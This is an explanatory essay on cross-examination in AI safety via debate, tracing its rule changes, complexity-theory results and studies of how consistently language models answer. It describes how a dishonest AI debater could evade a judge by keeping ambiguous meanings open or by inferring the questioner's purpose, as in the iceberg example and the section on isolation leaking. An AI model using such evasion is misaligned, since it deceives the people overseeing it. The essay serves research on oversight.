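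The other substitute uses teams of two. Alice and Bob debate and write notes about what they mean while their partners are out of the room. If Alice thinks Bob has changed an answer to suit the later debate, she can challenge it. Bob's partner then reads the debate and notes only up to the statement at issue, and answers the same question. Alice's partner reads the whole debate and both answers, and guesses which answer came from Bob's partner. If she guesses correctly, Alice's team wins. She should be able to do better than chance only if Bob's answer shows signs of what happened later. Barnes and colleagues had not tried this method when they described it.

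Commenters quickly found problems with it. Alice's partner has a 50% chance of guessing correctly even if she learns nothing from the answers. A dishonest team with only a 20% chance of convincing the judge therefore has a better chance of winning if it challenges an innocent answer at once, even if a wrong guess loses the debate. One commenter called this a fatal flaw and said a baseless challenge should have almost no chance of succeeding.

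A challenge also leaks information. Alice's partner reads the whole debate, so she learns which of two conflicting answers would now help her own team. A dishonest debater in trouble could make a challenge just to let its partner know which answer would help. Allowing only one challenge per debate wouldn't solve this if the teams shared it, because the dishonest team could use it early and leave the honest team without one.

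A commenter suggested replacing the guess with a yes-or-no question that Bob and his partner would both answer, with Alice winning outright if their answers differed. This removes the coin toss, and Alice's partner no longer has to read anything. But Alice could ask an obscure, irrelevant question on which even an honest pair would probably disagree, such as a subtler version of whether a falling tree makes a sound if nobody hears it. A dishonest pair could also agree to answer "yes" to everything. Another commenter proposed randomly reversing the question for one of them, so that one is asked "Is the animal a dog?" and the other "Is the animal not a dog?". This would catch a pair that always answers "yes", but only with questions that Alice can easily reverse. Open questions would reveal more, but somebody would have to decide whether "dog" and "canine" count as the same answer.

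By December 2020, Barnes and Christiano had dropped the guessing contest. In their revised version, Bob's partner sees the debate only up to the original statement and then answers Alice's questions himself. Alice doesn't automatically gain anything if the partner's answers differ from Bob's, so she has much less reason to make baseless challenges or ask obscure questions. Bob has good reason to leave clear notes, but his partner is a different person and may honestly disagree with him about anything the notes leave out. The partner also remembers every question he has answered, so Alice can't get ten independent answers by asking him the same question ten times, as she could with saved copies of a model.

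## Why separate copies or a full written record bind a debater

Barnes and colleagues could only sketch why cross-examination should work when no single question settles what a debater meant, but they also had a more exact argument from complexity theory. It replaces the human judge with an efficient algorithm and measures how hard a problem that algorithm can settle by listening to two debaters who can compute anything. With ordinary debate, the judge can settle problems in a class called PSPACE. According to Barnes and colleagues, cross-examination extends this to NEXP, a class that includes PSPACE and is probably much larger. The gain comes from stopping a debater from fitting its answers about an earlier claim to what has happened since, because the judge's ability and the debaters' knowledge are the same in both cases.

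### What ordinary debate can settle

Complexity theorists measure a problem's difficulty by how fast the work of solving it grows with n, the length of the question. They treat polynomial growth, such as n² or n³, as manageable, but exponential growth, such as 2ⁿ, soon makes the work impossible. The judge in these proofs is limited to polynomial time. According to Irving and colleagues, such a judge without debate can handle at most the problems in the class NP, by checking a short proof that somebody gives it.

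PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. This can be a very long time, because a machine with only 100 bits of memory can pass through 2¹⁰⁰ states before it has to repeat one. NEXP contains the problems whose yes-answers have proofs that may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. One example is deciding whether a map with 2¹⁰⁰ countries can be coloured with three colours so that no neighbours match, given a short program that works out whether any two countries share a border. A valid colouring would prove that the answer is yes, but it would be too long for anyone to write down or read.

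Debate can settle any question in PSPACE by repeatedly halving a computation, as in the prime-counting game. Suppose Alice says a computation of a trillion steps ends in "yes", and Bob disagrees. Alice states what is in the machine's memory at the halfway point, and Bob picks which half to examine. After 40 rounds, they are arguing about a single step, which the judge can check. Doubling the length of the computation adds only one round, so even an exponentially long computation takes a polynomial number of rounds. But the judge has to read Alice's descriptions of the memory, so the memory must be small.

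Ordinary debate can't go beyond PSPACE either. Barnes and colleagues point out that a computer with about as much memory as the transcript needs could work out who wins by trying every line of play in turn. The match between PSPACE and such games was known long before AI debate. In *Games, Complexity Classes, and Approximation Algorithms*, Feigenbaum (1998) surveyed research on games between two players with unlimited computing power and a polynomial-time referee. If both players see everything, the referee can settle exactly the problems in PSPACE. This remains true if coin tosses replace one of the players, or if the referee reads only a few bits of a suitably encoded game.

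On the map question, a debater who falsely says that a three-colouring exists can make up each country's colour when asked, choosing it to fit the colours already given. A debate of a few thousand moves touches a few thousand countries, which may be three-colourable even though the whole map isn't.

### A record that nobody writes down

Now suppose the opponent can question copies of that debater, all saved at the start, and asks each copy for the colour of one country. The copy asked about country 17 doesn't know what colour another copy gave neighbouring country 52. If the copies always give the same colour for the same country, their answers together colour the whole map. No valid colouring exists, so at least two neighbouring countries must have the same colour. The honest opponent asks about those two and shows the judge both answers.

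Barnes and colleagues make this argument about the long computation from their account of ambiguity, where each state is too large for the judge to read. The honest debater asks a fresh copy for a single bit of the memory at a single step, such as whether bit 300 at step 5,000 is a 0 or a 1. Copies may vary in their answers, so the bit's value is whichever answer they give more than half the time. Doing this for every bit at every step would produce a complete table of the computation. Nobody could draw up this table, but how the debater's copies tend to answer already determines every entry.

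The dishonest debater's conclusion is false, so the table must contain an error. Unless its start or end already contradicts what the debater has claimed, some step in it doesn't follow from the step before. The honest debater steers the halving game towards that step. There, the dishonest debater has to state the few bits the step involves. If it gives the values in the table, the judge can see that the step is wrong. If it changes one of them, the honest debater asks fresh copies for that bit. Each copy has a better than even chance of giving the value in the table, so the chance that ten copies all fail to contradict the debater is less than 1 in 1,000. An exact tie doesn't help the debater, because half of its copies will contradict it whichever value it picks.

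Each step of the computation in this example determines the next, so the debater has no choices to make. The method reaches NEXP because it also works when the debater does have choices, as with the map. The debater can choose any colouring, just as someone proving a statement can choose the proof, and the copies then hold it to that choice.

Barnes and colleagues say that debate with cross-examination can solve problems in NEXP, and they link to a separate proof. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* likewise credits them with extending debate to "all of NEXP". Both statements give only a lower bound on the method's power. NEXP is unlikely to be the exact limit, because the rules are the same for both sides. If debaters can settle every question whose yes-answer has an exponentially long proof, they can swap sides and settle every question whose no-answer has one. Those questions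 form the class coNEXP, so cross-examination of both debaters could match NEXP exactly only if NEXP and coNEXP were the same class.

Research on forgetful players supports the same conclusion. *A Game-Theoretic Classification of Interactive Complexity Classes* (Feigenbaum, Koller and Shor, 1995) studied what a referee can settle when players lack information or can't remember earlier moves. In Feigenbaum's summary, if the players keep secrets from each other but remember everything they have seen, the referee can settle the problems solvable in exponential time (the class EXP, which lies between PSPACE and NEXP). If only the player arguing for "yes" forgets earlier moves, the referee can settle exactly NEXP. If only the player arguing for "no" forgets, the class is coNEXP. If both forget, the answer is "almost-tight". A fresh copy of a debater behaves much like a player who has forgotten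 the game, although these papers were not about copies. A player's bad memory helps the referee because a player who can't remember what it said needs a policy for every question, and that policy can contain a mistake.

### Suspects in separate rooms

Voss's suggestion to Christiano drew on research about provers who cannot talk to each other. A prover is a party with unlimited computing power that tries to convince a weaker verifier, and it may be dishonest. This work began with *Multi-Prover Interactive Proofs* (Ben-Or, Goldwasser and colleagues, 1988), which compares two provers to suspects with a joint alibi. The suspects can rehearse for as long as they like, but the interrogator then questions them in separate rooms, and neither can anticipate the questions or hear the other's answers.

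Ben-Or and colleagues wanted a new basis for cryptography. Cryptographers often need one party to commit to a bit, a 0 or a 1, without revealing it yet. The usual methods assume that some mathematical functions are easy to compute and hard to reverse, and in 1988 there were few candidates for such functions. Ben-Or and colleagues replaced that assumption with the physical separation of two provers. One prover commits to the bit, and the other later reveals it.

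The provers share a secret list of random digits, each 0, 1 or 2. For each commitment, the verifier picks one of two rules and tells only the committing prover which it is. The plain rule leaves the next shared digit unchanged, and the swap rule turns 1 into 2 and 2 into 1. The committing prover applies the rule to the digit, adds the bit it is committing to (with 3 becoming 0), and sends the result. The verifier learns nothing about the bit from this result, because the digit is random. Later, the verifier asks the revealing prover for the digit and uses it to work out the bit.

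Suppose the digit is 0 and the bit is 0, so the committing prover sends 0 under either rule. To claim that the bit was 1, the revealing prover has to name a digit that the rule turns into 2, since 2 plus 1 wraps around to 0. That digit is 2 under the plain rule and 1 under the swap rule. The revealing prover doesn't know which rule the verifier picked, so the lie succeeds at most half the time. Committing to the same bit 20 times reduces the chance to about one in a million.

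If one prover did both jobs, it would know the rule and could always name a digit that made its lie work. Similarly, a debater who hears the objection before explaining its words can choose an explanation that protects its lie. A saved copy is more like the revealing prover, which knows enough to tell the truth but doesn't know the rule it would need to lie safely. Cross-examination has weaker isolation requirements than the scheme of Ben-Or and colleagues, because nobody needs to keep the debater's meaning secret from the judge.

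Fortnow, Rompel and Sipser, in *On the Power of Multi-Prover Interactive Protocols*, showed that a verifier can learn exactly as much from separated provers as from a fixed table of answers prepared before the questioning. Their proof relies on majority answers, as Barnes and colleagues' argument does. The verifier arranges a large crowd of provers in random order and puts each question to the next n in line. If they disagree, it rejects the proof. The answers that the majority of the crowd would give form a fixed table. The provers can get a different answer accepted only if all n provers questioned happen to be in the minority. Fortnow and colleagues bound the chance of this at (2/3)ⁿ for each question, which is about 1 in 3,300 when n is 20. So the provers can do hardly any better than if they had all read from the table.

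So separated provers can't take the verifier beyond NEXP, because a machine that could guess a whole table of exponential size could then try every possible run of the questioning and check whether the verifier would usually accept. Babai, Fortnow and Lund, in *Non-Deterministic Exponential Time Has Two-Prover Interactive Protocols*, proved that separated provers can reach NEXP. This gives an exact answer, which the results about debate do not. A single prover gets the verifier only to PSPACE. Babai and colleagues attribute the jump to one small difference, which is that a single prover, unlike a fixed table, can let its answers depend on earlier questions.

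Two provers are enough. The verifier asks the first prover all its questions, then asks the second prover one of them, chosen at random. The second prover hears only that question, so it can't adapt its answer to the others and behaves like the table. Suppose the verifier asks 100 questions and the first prover departs from the table on one of them. The verifier has only a 1% chance of choosing that question, but after 1,000 repetitions the chance of missing the lie every time is about 1 in 23,000.

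A random check is still very unlikely to hit a single error in an exponentially long proof. Babai and colleagues therefore have the provers rewrite the proof as the values of a low-degree polynomial. Two different such polynomials agree at few points, much as two different straight lines cross at most once, so errors in a false proof show up almost everywhere. Debate needs no such encoding, because the opponent already knows where the error is and wants the judge to find it. Babai and colleagues also mention an earlier game that looks even more like cross-examination, in which two players on one side can't communicate and a single opponent can talk to both. Peterson and Reif showed that this game corresponds to NEXP.

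This encoding also makes the theorem hard to apply to AI. It requires a formula for whatever the verifier is checking, and nobody has a formula for whether a person would find a study flawed or a contract fair. Complexity theorists represent the source of such judgements as an oracle, a black box that answers questions. Fortnow and colleagues found an oracle for which separated provers lose much of their power, and Hartmanis, Håstad and colleagues (1992) showed that this happens for almost all oracles. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* concludes that competition has to replace the algebra. If an opponent points to the bad step, the judge can ask a person about it.

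### Writing everything out

Saved copies fix a table without anyone writing it down, but a debater can also write the table down if it is short enough. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* does this to make debate practical for debaters with limited computing power. The honest debater should need little more work than it takes to solve the problem, and should still win against a dishonest debater with unlimited time. The paper's example is a model drafting a long legal contract, in which one misplaced comma may cost millions. Experts can't read every contract in the training data, but they could rule on one disputed clause in each.

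Under its Definition 5.2, a "debate with cross-examination" lets both debaters and the judge question independent copies of either debater that cannot communicate with each other. It also lets the judge look up chosen parts of the transcript instead of reading it all. These permissions bind a debater in different ways, and only questioning copies is cross-examination as Barnes and colleagues used the term.

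Theorem 5.3 concerns a problem that takes T steps to solve, where some of the steps ask for a human judgement on a text of length l. Debater A writes out the whole computation. Debater B names one step that it says is wrong, and the judge checks that step. The costs are:

- time proportional to T log T for an honest debater,
- time proportional to l log T for the judge,
- a fixed number of human judgements, however large T is.

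The log T term is there because the judge has to read the number of the step B named, which is only 20 bits long for a million steps. Without these permissions, the paper's Theorem 5.1 uses the halving game, and the judge's time grows with the size of the machine's memory. Writing everything out prevents this growth because the judge never needs a description of a whole state. A therefore gains nothing by making its descriptions vague.

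The record binds A because every later step uses the same entries. Suppose A writes at line 40 that a study followed 60 students, and lines 90 and 200 both use that number. A can't treat it as 60 in one calculation and 600 in the other, because B can point to whichever line fails to match line 40. The judge then compares the two lines. B doesn't have to guess what A meant or predict what a copy of A would answer.

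In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) worked out how little of the record the judge has to read. They treat the computation as a circuit, a network of simple gates that each combine two bits into one. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob names a gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads Bob's choice, that gate's output and its two inputs, which total log₂ s + 3 bits for a circuit of s gates, or about 23 bits for a million gates. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this method cross-examination, although it doesn't use separate copies of a debater.

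Brown-Cohen and colleagues also apply the trick to the judge's own work. After an ordinary debate, Alice writes out every step by which the judge would reach a verdict, and Bob looks for a mistake. The judge then checks only one of those steps. For any problem that ordinary debate can settle, the judge therefore needs to read only a number of bits proportional to log n. They prove that the judge can't do much better, even by using randomness, if the answer depends on every bit of the question. But the method works only if both debaters know exactly how the judge reasons. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list as an open question what happens when the judge is a language model, whose workings the debaters can't write out as a circuit.

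A judge that reads so few bits can't go beyond PSPACE, except through fixed advice that it may receive for each question length. An address of about log n bits can point to only polynomially many places, so the rest of a longer record would go unread. To look up one of 2¹⁰⁰ entries, the judge would need a 100-bit address, which is still easy to read. A judge that could read addresses of that length could settle the map question if somebody wrote out all the colours. Nobody can write out that many, but saved copies let a debater consult any entry in the record without anyone producing the rest.

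### Using copies to toss a coin

People often disagree with one another and with their own earlier judgements. Theorem 6.2 in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* accounts for this by treating a human judgement as random, with some probability of "yes". The theorem also uses copies of the debaters, but not to catch contradictions.

The paper's example is a researcher who wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn. Her plan tells the model to search for studies, leave out any with clear methodological flaws, keep only randomised trials that ran for at least six weeks, and analyse the results statistically. Whether a study is clearly flawed is a matter of judgement. Debater A has to state the probability that a person would call a study flawed, and gives 3/4 for one study.

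The computation needs a definite verdict to continue, so the debaters have to draw one at random, with a 3/4 chance of "flawed". Neither debater can do this alone, because A would choose whichever verdict helped its conclusion and B would choose the other. So each debater asks a copy of the other for a random number between 0 and 1, and the debaters add the two numbers and drop any whole part. If the copies give 0.7 and 0.6, the sum is 1.3 and the result is 0.3. That is below 0.75, so the study counts as flawed and A leaves it out.

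If either number is truly random, the result is too, whatever the other number is. But a copy that saw the other's number before answering could choose the result. If it saw 0.7 and wanted 0.9, it would say 0.2. Isolation prevents this by making the two choices effectively simultaneous. The copies don't have to be consistent with anything, and they have no earlier claim to explain. A trusted source of random numbers would also work, and the paper's computer-checked version of the theorem uses one.

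The record of the probabilities A stated and the verdicts that followed from them binds A. If B thinks A's estimate of 3/4 is wrong, it stops the debate there and the judge puts the question to human raters. A wins if the share of raters who call the study flawed is close enough to 3/4, so A can still skew its estimates slightly. If B never stops the debate, A's conclusion stands. An honest debater wins with probability at least 3/5, and repeating the debate can bring that probability as close to 1 as desired.

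The number of human judgements needed depends on how sensitive the conclusion is to small errors. The paper measures this sensitivity as K. If every judgement's probability shifts by at most some small amount, the probability of the final answer shifts by less than K times that amount. An average over many studies should have a low K, because no single study matters much. A chain of reasoning in which each step depends on the last may have a K as large as T, the number of steps. The number of human judgements the judge needs is proportional to K², so the method saves a lot of work only when K is far below the square root of T. For a million steps, K must be far below 1,000.

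Even when K is only 1, a disputed judgement needs about 20 million human ratings with the constants printed in the paper. Nobody would run the protocol with the printed constants, and the computer-checked proof uses different ones. But "a constant number of human judgements" only means a number that doesn't grow with the task, and it may still be enormous.

### What each method costs

| | Questioning saved copies | Writing out every step | Tossing coins with copies |
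|---|---|---|---|
| What the debater can't change | How its copies tend to answer each question | Any line it has written | The probabilities it has stated and the verdicts drawn from them |
| How the opponent finds the flaw | By knowing how the copies would answer | By reading the record | By reading the record |
| Main cost | Debaters able to handle an exponentially large computation | Time to write and read all T steps | The same, and human judgements that grow with K² |
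| When it fails | The copies learn which answer will help | The record is too long, or people can't judge its steps | Small errors add up to a different conclusion |

The debaters' unlimited computing power in the table's first column matters because the honest debater has to find one bad entry among perhaps 2¹⁰⁰, and ten questions are too few to search them all. The honest debater must therefore already know how the copies would answer everything, so the argument depends on Barnes and colleagues' assumption that the debaters share all their knowledge. Real debaters have limits, which a dishonest one can exploit with an obfuscated argument.

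*Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, a 2020 post, ranks several proposals for supervising AI by the complexity classes they reach. One commenter objected that nobody can build a machine that solves problems beyond polynomial time, so nobody can build debaters that play optimally in these games. Proofs about optimal play would then not show that the debaters people do build are safe. Another commenter replied that such proofs are still worth having, just as engineers have more trust in a learning algorithm that would find the best policy given unlimited computing power. He also warned against reading the classes too literally, since he can solve small cases of problems that are hard in general but can't multiply a trillion numbers together, which counts as easy. The reply seems right about the purpose of the proofs, which can show that a rule has no loophole for a debater who plays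 perfectly, but not that an honest debater with ordinary abilities will find the flaw in time.

Written records avoid that problem but have another. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post about doubly-efficient debate, states the central assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie if the computation breaks down into steps that a person can judge. An AI system might reach a correct answer in reasonable time by a route that nobody could lay out in such steps. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* does not settle that case. It also assumes that the debaters can predict human judgements very accurately, since A has to state the right probability and B has to notice a wrong one.

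A record in ordinary prose binds a debater less firmly than a circuit does. Line 40 can't change, but if a phrase in it has two readings, A can still choose between them when B objects. The proofs rule this out by making each entry a bit. A debate in English can combine the two methods well by having the debater write out its full argument and letting the opponent question saved copies of the debater about any wording that remains unclear.

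### How isolation leaks

A saved copy can't read the later debate, but it can read the question. This alone doesn't undermine the argument about the table. The table records how copies tend to answer each question, so each entry already reflects anything the question gives away. But the argument does require the honest debater to ask the same question whichever step it means to attack.

In the iceberg debate, a copy that is asked "Does 'the iceberg' include the air inside it?" has to choose one meaning for the whole argument. Suppose the honest debater instead asks, "When you say that the iceberg's displacement increases, do you include the air?" and then, "When you say that the water spills over, do you include the air?" Each question now identifies a step. The safe reading is the ice alone in the first step and the whole iceberg in the second, so the copies can answer the two questions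 differently, and every copy that is asked the same question will agree. The dishonest debater has two tables, one for each step, and neither contains the flaw. The honest debater can show the judge both answers, but it then has to rely again on explaining the trick, which was unreliable in the 2019 trials.

A questioner should therefore ask about the phrase without mentioning the inference that depends on it. This is difficult because follow-up questions tend to focus on the weak point, and a copy that has seen the earlier questions can learn more about the questioner's purpose from a follow-up than a fresh copy could. Training may make the problem worse. A model that has played thousands of debates could learn that questions about what a word includes usually come before an attack on a particular kind of step. Separate copies could then make the same good guess about a question's purpose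 without communicating.

In Ben-Or and colleagues' scheme the questions are random, so the suspects can't infer much from them. A debater asks about the words that matter, so its questions reveal more. One remedy is to hide the important question among others. After every statement, the operator could ask a copy what each main term means, in fixed wording, and store the answers until somebody needs them. The copy would then learn nothing from being questioned. This takes a lot of extra computation, most of it spent on words that nobody will dispute. Mixing a few decoys with the real questions would take less computation and make the copy less certain which questions matter, though it could still learn something from them.

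Babai and colleagues noticed that provers might also learn something from when a message arrives, even if they learn nothing from its contents. Their definition rules this out, and they add that a verifier could also prevent it by fixing the sender, recipient and time of every message in advance. The equivalent for debate is to give copies no clock, no count of earlier questions and no sign of which round the main debate has reached.

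It also matters how many questions each copy gets. Fortnow and colleagues found that a verifier can't run many tests on separated provers at once and treat the results as independent, contrary to a claim in an earlier version of their paper. Provers who can't communicate can still let their answer to one question depend on the others in the same batch, and so make their failures coincide. In Babai and colleagues' two-prover test, a verifier can safely run the tests one after another, even if the provers talk between rounds, because each round uses a new random check. For a debater with saved copies, it is therefore better to put one question to each copy. Ten questions to a single copy are a weaker test because it can make its answers fit together.

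## How to tell evasion from ordinary inconsistency

Copies of an honest debater can contradict each other too. Language models choose words partly at random, react to small changes in wording, and sometimes have no settled answer to a question. If two copies disagree about what "the iceberg" meant, the debater may be keeping two meanings available, or one copy may have answered carelessly.

The 2020 rules make little allowance for carelessness. Barnes and colleagues told judges to assume that at least one debater is perfectly honest and never misleads, so a debater should lose if there is compelling evidence that it has misled. An honest debater could lose over one careless reply, since the questioner chooses which of about ten answers the judge sees.

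### How often models change their answers

On questions with a right answer, a model's total score may barely change between runs. In *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026), the total scores of GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek Chat 3.2 varied by at most 1.6 percentage points over five runs. But many individual answers can change while the total stays steady, if about as many go from wrong to right as from right to wrong.

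In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found that models can answer inconsistently when only the wording of a question changes. They switched off random sampling and gave 13 models several paraphrases of each question. For a small Qwen model on one set of questions, taking the majority grade across paraphrases did not change overall accuracy, but it changed the grade on 23% of the questions. GPT-4.1, a stronger model from 2025, got conflicting grades on 29.7% of the short factual questions in the SimpleQA test and 7.7% of the problems in a maths test.

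These figures don't directly measure contradictions. Factual answers were graded "correct", "incorrect" or "not attempted", so some of the conflicts are between a wrong answer and a refusal to guess, and two different wrong answers count as agreement.

A model's answers can vary a great deal between runs when a question has no settled answer. For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the same scenarios about nuclear policy five times each. All five of a model's answers agreed on 99% of prompts about whether a state should pursue nuclear weapons (nearly always "no"), but on only 43% of prompts about how far to escalate a crisis, with rates ranging from 25% for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 72% for Gemini. On 24% of the escalation prompts, a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in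 some runs and a non-nuclear option in others.

Jensen and colleagues shuffled the options every time, so the order may explain some of the changes. It probably explains few of them, because models chose each of the five positions at close to the 20% rate expected by chance. For comparison, a model that departed from its usual answer 5% of the time would give five matching answers on 77% of prompts.

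None of these studies involved asking a model what it had meant by an earlier statement, so their rates are only a rough guide to cross-examination. But they suggest that no single error rate will apply to every question.

### What ten questions can show

Suppose an honest debater's copies contradict its stated meaning 5% of the time. If the questioner asks ten copies, the chance of getting at least one contradiction to show the judge is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If a dishonest debater's copies split evenly between two meanings, that chance is 1 − 0.5¹⁰, or about 99.9%.

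The rule therefore catches almost every debater whose copies split evenly, but it also produces evidence against an honest debater in two cases out of five. If the questioner asks ten questions about each of five phrases, the chance of at least one contradiction from the honest debater rises to 92%.

Requiring more contradictions helps a great deal. If each copy contradicts the debater with probability p, the chance of exactly k contradictions in ten answers is C(10, k) pᵏ(1 − p)¹⁰⁻ᵏ, where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose which k copies they come from. Adding up these chances gives the following:

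| Contradictions required | Copies stray 5% of the time | Copies stray 20% of the time | Copies split evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 40% | 89% | 99.9% |
| At least 2 | 9% | 62% | 99% |
| At least 3 | 1% | 32% | 95% |
| At least 4 | 0.1% | 12% | 83% |

A rule that requires four contradictions usually misses a debater whose copies stray 20% of the time. But its copies give the same meaning the other 80% of the time, so its opponent can attack whichever step is false under that meaning. It matters more to catch a debater whose copies split evenly, because the complexity argument relies on catching a debater that contradicts what at least half of its copies would say. The rule catches such a debater at least 83% of the time.

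Using more copies makes both kinds of mistake rarer. With forty copies and a threshold of ten contradictions, a debater whose copies split evenly escapes detection about once in 3,000 times, and the honest debater is wrongly flagged about once in 50,000.

All of this assumes that the answers are independent and that every question has the same error rate. Separate random draws from identical copies should be close to independent, but the second assumption is doubtful. An average of 5% could also come from a debater whose copies split evenly on one question in ten and always agree on the rest. The four-contradiction rule would then flag an honest debater on about 8% of questions instead of 0.1%. Asking more copies wouldn't help, because the honest debater's copies are divided on those questions, and measuring the split more accurately wouldn't show what caused it.

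### Cross-examining a model to find factual errors

*LM vs LM* (Cohen, Hamri and colleagues, 2023), an early experiment in cross-examining language models, tested for factual mistakes rather than evasion. One model made a claim, such as "The Greek god of marriage is Hera", and another model, the examiner, questioned it. The examiner could ask follow-up questions for up to five turns before declaring the claim correct or incorrect. In this example, the first model named Hymenaeus when asked who the god of marriage was, so the examiner rejected its claim about Hera.

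In one test, Cohen and colleagues had ChatGPT play both examiner and examinee on 1,000 factual questions from the PopQA collection. They ran each examination three times and rejected a claim if at least two runs went against it. This caught 84% of the false claims, and 87% of the rejected claims were false. Asking the model "Are you sure?" caught only 36% of the false claims. ChatGPT's original answers were right about 46% of the time, which implies that the examiner also rejected roughly 15% of the correct claims. That rate of false accusations may be acceptable for flagging answers to recheck, but it is high for a procedure that decides who wins a debate.

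Repeating the examination reduced both kinds of mistake. When GPT-3 examined its own answers to another set of questions, a single examination caught 67% of the false claims, and 71% of the claims it rejected were false. Taking the majority verdict of three examinations raised those figures to 77% and 79%.

Unlike isolated copies, the model under examination could see its earlier answers, so it had a better chance of staying consistent. It also had no reward for deceiving the examiner. The experiment is good evidence that contradictions helped to expose errors in 2023 models, but it provides little evidence about how to recognise a deliberately evasive debater.

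*Cross-Examiner* (2025) describes a more structured successor. The examiner extracts simple facts from a model's answer and explanation and uses them to write yes-or-no questions. For each question, it also writes down the answer that follows from the explanation, and a separate checker compares this with the model's actual reply. A debate could borrow this idea by requiring the questioner to state in advance which answer would count as a contradiction, so that it can't read ten replies and then decide that one looks suspicious.

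### Testing consistency without knowing the answer

Contradictions can expose a mistake even when nobody knows the truth. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) gives the example of a model that puts Argentina's chance of winning the World Cup at 50%. To be consistent, the model must also give Argentina at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. If it doesn't, at least one of the forecasts is wrong, though the contradiction doesn't show which.

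When Fluri and colleagues paraphrased questions about future events, GPT-4's forecasts differed by more than 20 percentage points in 12.5% of cases. They repeated the experiment with identical wording and found that randomness accounted for less than a fifth of the large discrepancies. So a questioner who rewords a question for each copy of an honest debater will probably get more contradictions than one who repeats it exactly.

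It also makes sense to treat a small discrepancy differently from a large one. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, measure inconsistency as the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against a model's forecasts. If the model gives probability p to an event and q to the event not happening, the guaranteed profit is:

−2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

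The measure is zero when p and q add up to 1. It is about 0.01 for forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6, and nearly 0.06 for forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01, although both sums miss 1 by 0.1. The measure gives a higher score to inconsistencies that involve near-certain claims. A judge could likewise treat a contradiction as more serious if the debater had presented the claim as certain.

Honest mistakes were common even by this more tolerant standard. Paleka and colleagues counted any profit of 0.01 or more as a failure, and OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed 52% to 58% of the checks that compared its forecasts for an event and its negation. Forecasting is harder than explaining one's own words, so a debate would probably produce lower rates. But contradicting itself gave o1-mini no advantage, which makes it hard to treat a failed check as proof of dishonesty.

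Passing the checks doesn't prove much either. Paleka and colleagues found that more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate, but noted that a model could pass several checks by giving every event a 50% chance. They also found that adjusting a model's forecasts to satisfy particular checks didn't reliably improve its accuracy or its results on other checks. Similarly, when Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite, large violations of the negation check fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but large discrepancies between paraphrases rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

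### Fairer ways to use the answers

The simplest improvement is to show the judge a tally. "Nine copies said the ice alone, one included the air" takes hardly any longer to read than a single quotation, and it prevents the questioner from presenting a rare slip as typical. The tally has to cover every version of the question, or the questioner could try several wordings and report only the one that produced the most disagreement.

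Someone also has to decide which answers agree, because models rarely repeat a long answer word for word. *Ask Again* (2026) analyses lists that ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity gave in answer to repeated questions. At most 0.062% of the pairs of answers had identical text, yet ChatGPT's lists were usually very similar, scoring about 0.95 on a scale where 1 means the same items in the same order. Contradictions are easier to count if the copies choose from a few fixed options that include "neither".

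A judge can also use a tally to settle what a phrase means without accusing anyone of dishonesty. In Barnes and colleagues' iceberg example, the honest debater plans its attack around the copies' most common answer. The judge could adopt that answer as the official meaning even if the copies split six to four, and the opposing debater would then have to defend its argument using that meaning. The judge would need a higher threshold, such as four contradictions out of ten, only to conclude that the debater had been dishonest.

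Before drawing that conclusion, the operator could put the same question to copies of the model that have read the statement but aren't arguing for either side. If they are as divided as the debater's copies, the phrase is probably unclear. If they agree with one another, evasion becomes more likely. It is more likely still if the debater's answers change with each hint about the coming attack and always settle on the safer meaning, because ordinary carelessness should sometimes produce an answer that hurts the debater.

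It would be better to let the questioner ask broadly, but show the judge only contradictions that affect the disputed step, than to restrict questions to the disputed claim. Narrow questions would give an honest debater fewer chances to slip up on something irrelevant, but the copy can tell from them where the attack is coming from. If one copy says that a study followed 60 students and another says 61, the difference shouldn't matter in an argument that works equally well with either number.

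Asking each question in both its original and negated forms helps correct for copies that lean towards "yes" or "no". Half of them could answer "Does 'the iceberg' include the air?" and the other half "Does 'the iceberg' leave out the air?" If most copies in both halves say "yes", they may just be agreeable. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, found the opposite bias, with challenges shifting models' yes-or-no replies towards "no". Their experiments covered eleven leading models and about 760,000 replays. The effect of a challenge was several times larger when a model was already close to changing its answer, so an honest debater is most vulnerable to a leading question when the phrase is a borderline case.

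The question also shouldn't contain an argument. *Who Flips?* (2026) reports that seven models abandoned their answers about half the time on average after reading counterarguments, with a gap of 80 percentage points between the most and least stable models. If a questioner explains why the iceberg must include the air and then asks what the copy meant, the reply may show only how easily the model gives in.

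### When every copy makes the same mistake

All ten copies can agree on a wrong answer. In one of Cohen and colleagues' examples, a model claimed that an octahedron has eight corners (it has six). When the examiner asked how many corners there were, the model said eight again and added that three edges meet at each one, which is true of a cube. Cohen and colleagues read a sample of 96 examinations and found wrong supporting answers like this in about 80% of the cases where the examiner had accepted a false claim.

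In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied errors that a model repeated in all fifteen of its samples. On science questions, errors that varied between samples became much less common in larger models, but repeated errors did not. A method that looks for disagreement between samples was good at detecting the varying errors, but did about as well as guessing on the repeated ones, and sometimes worse.

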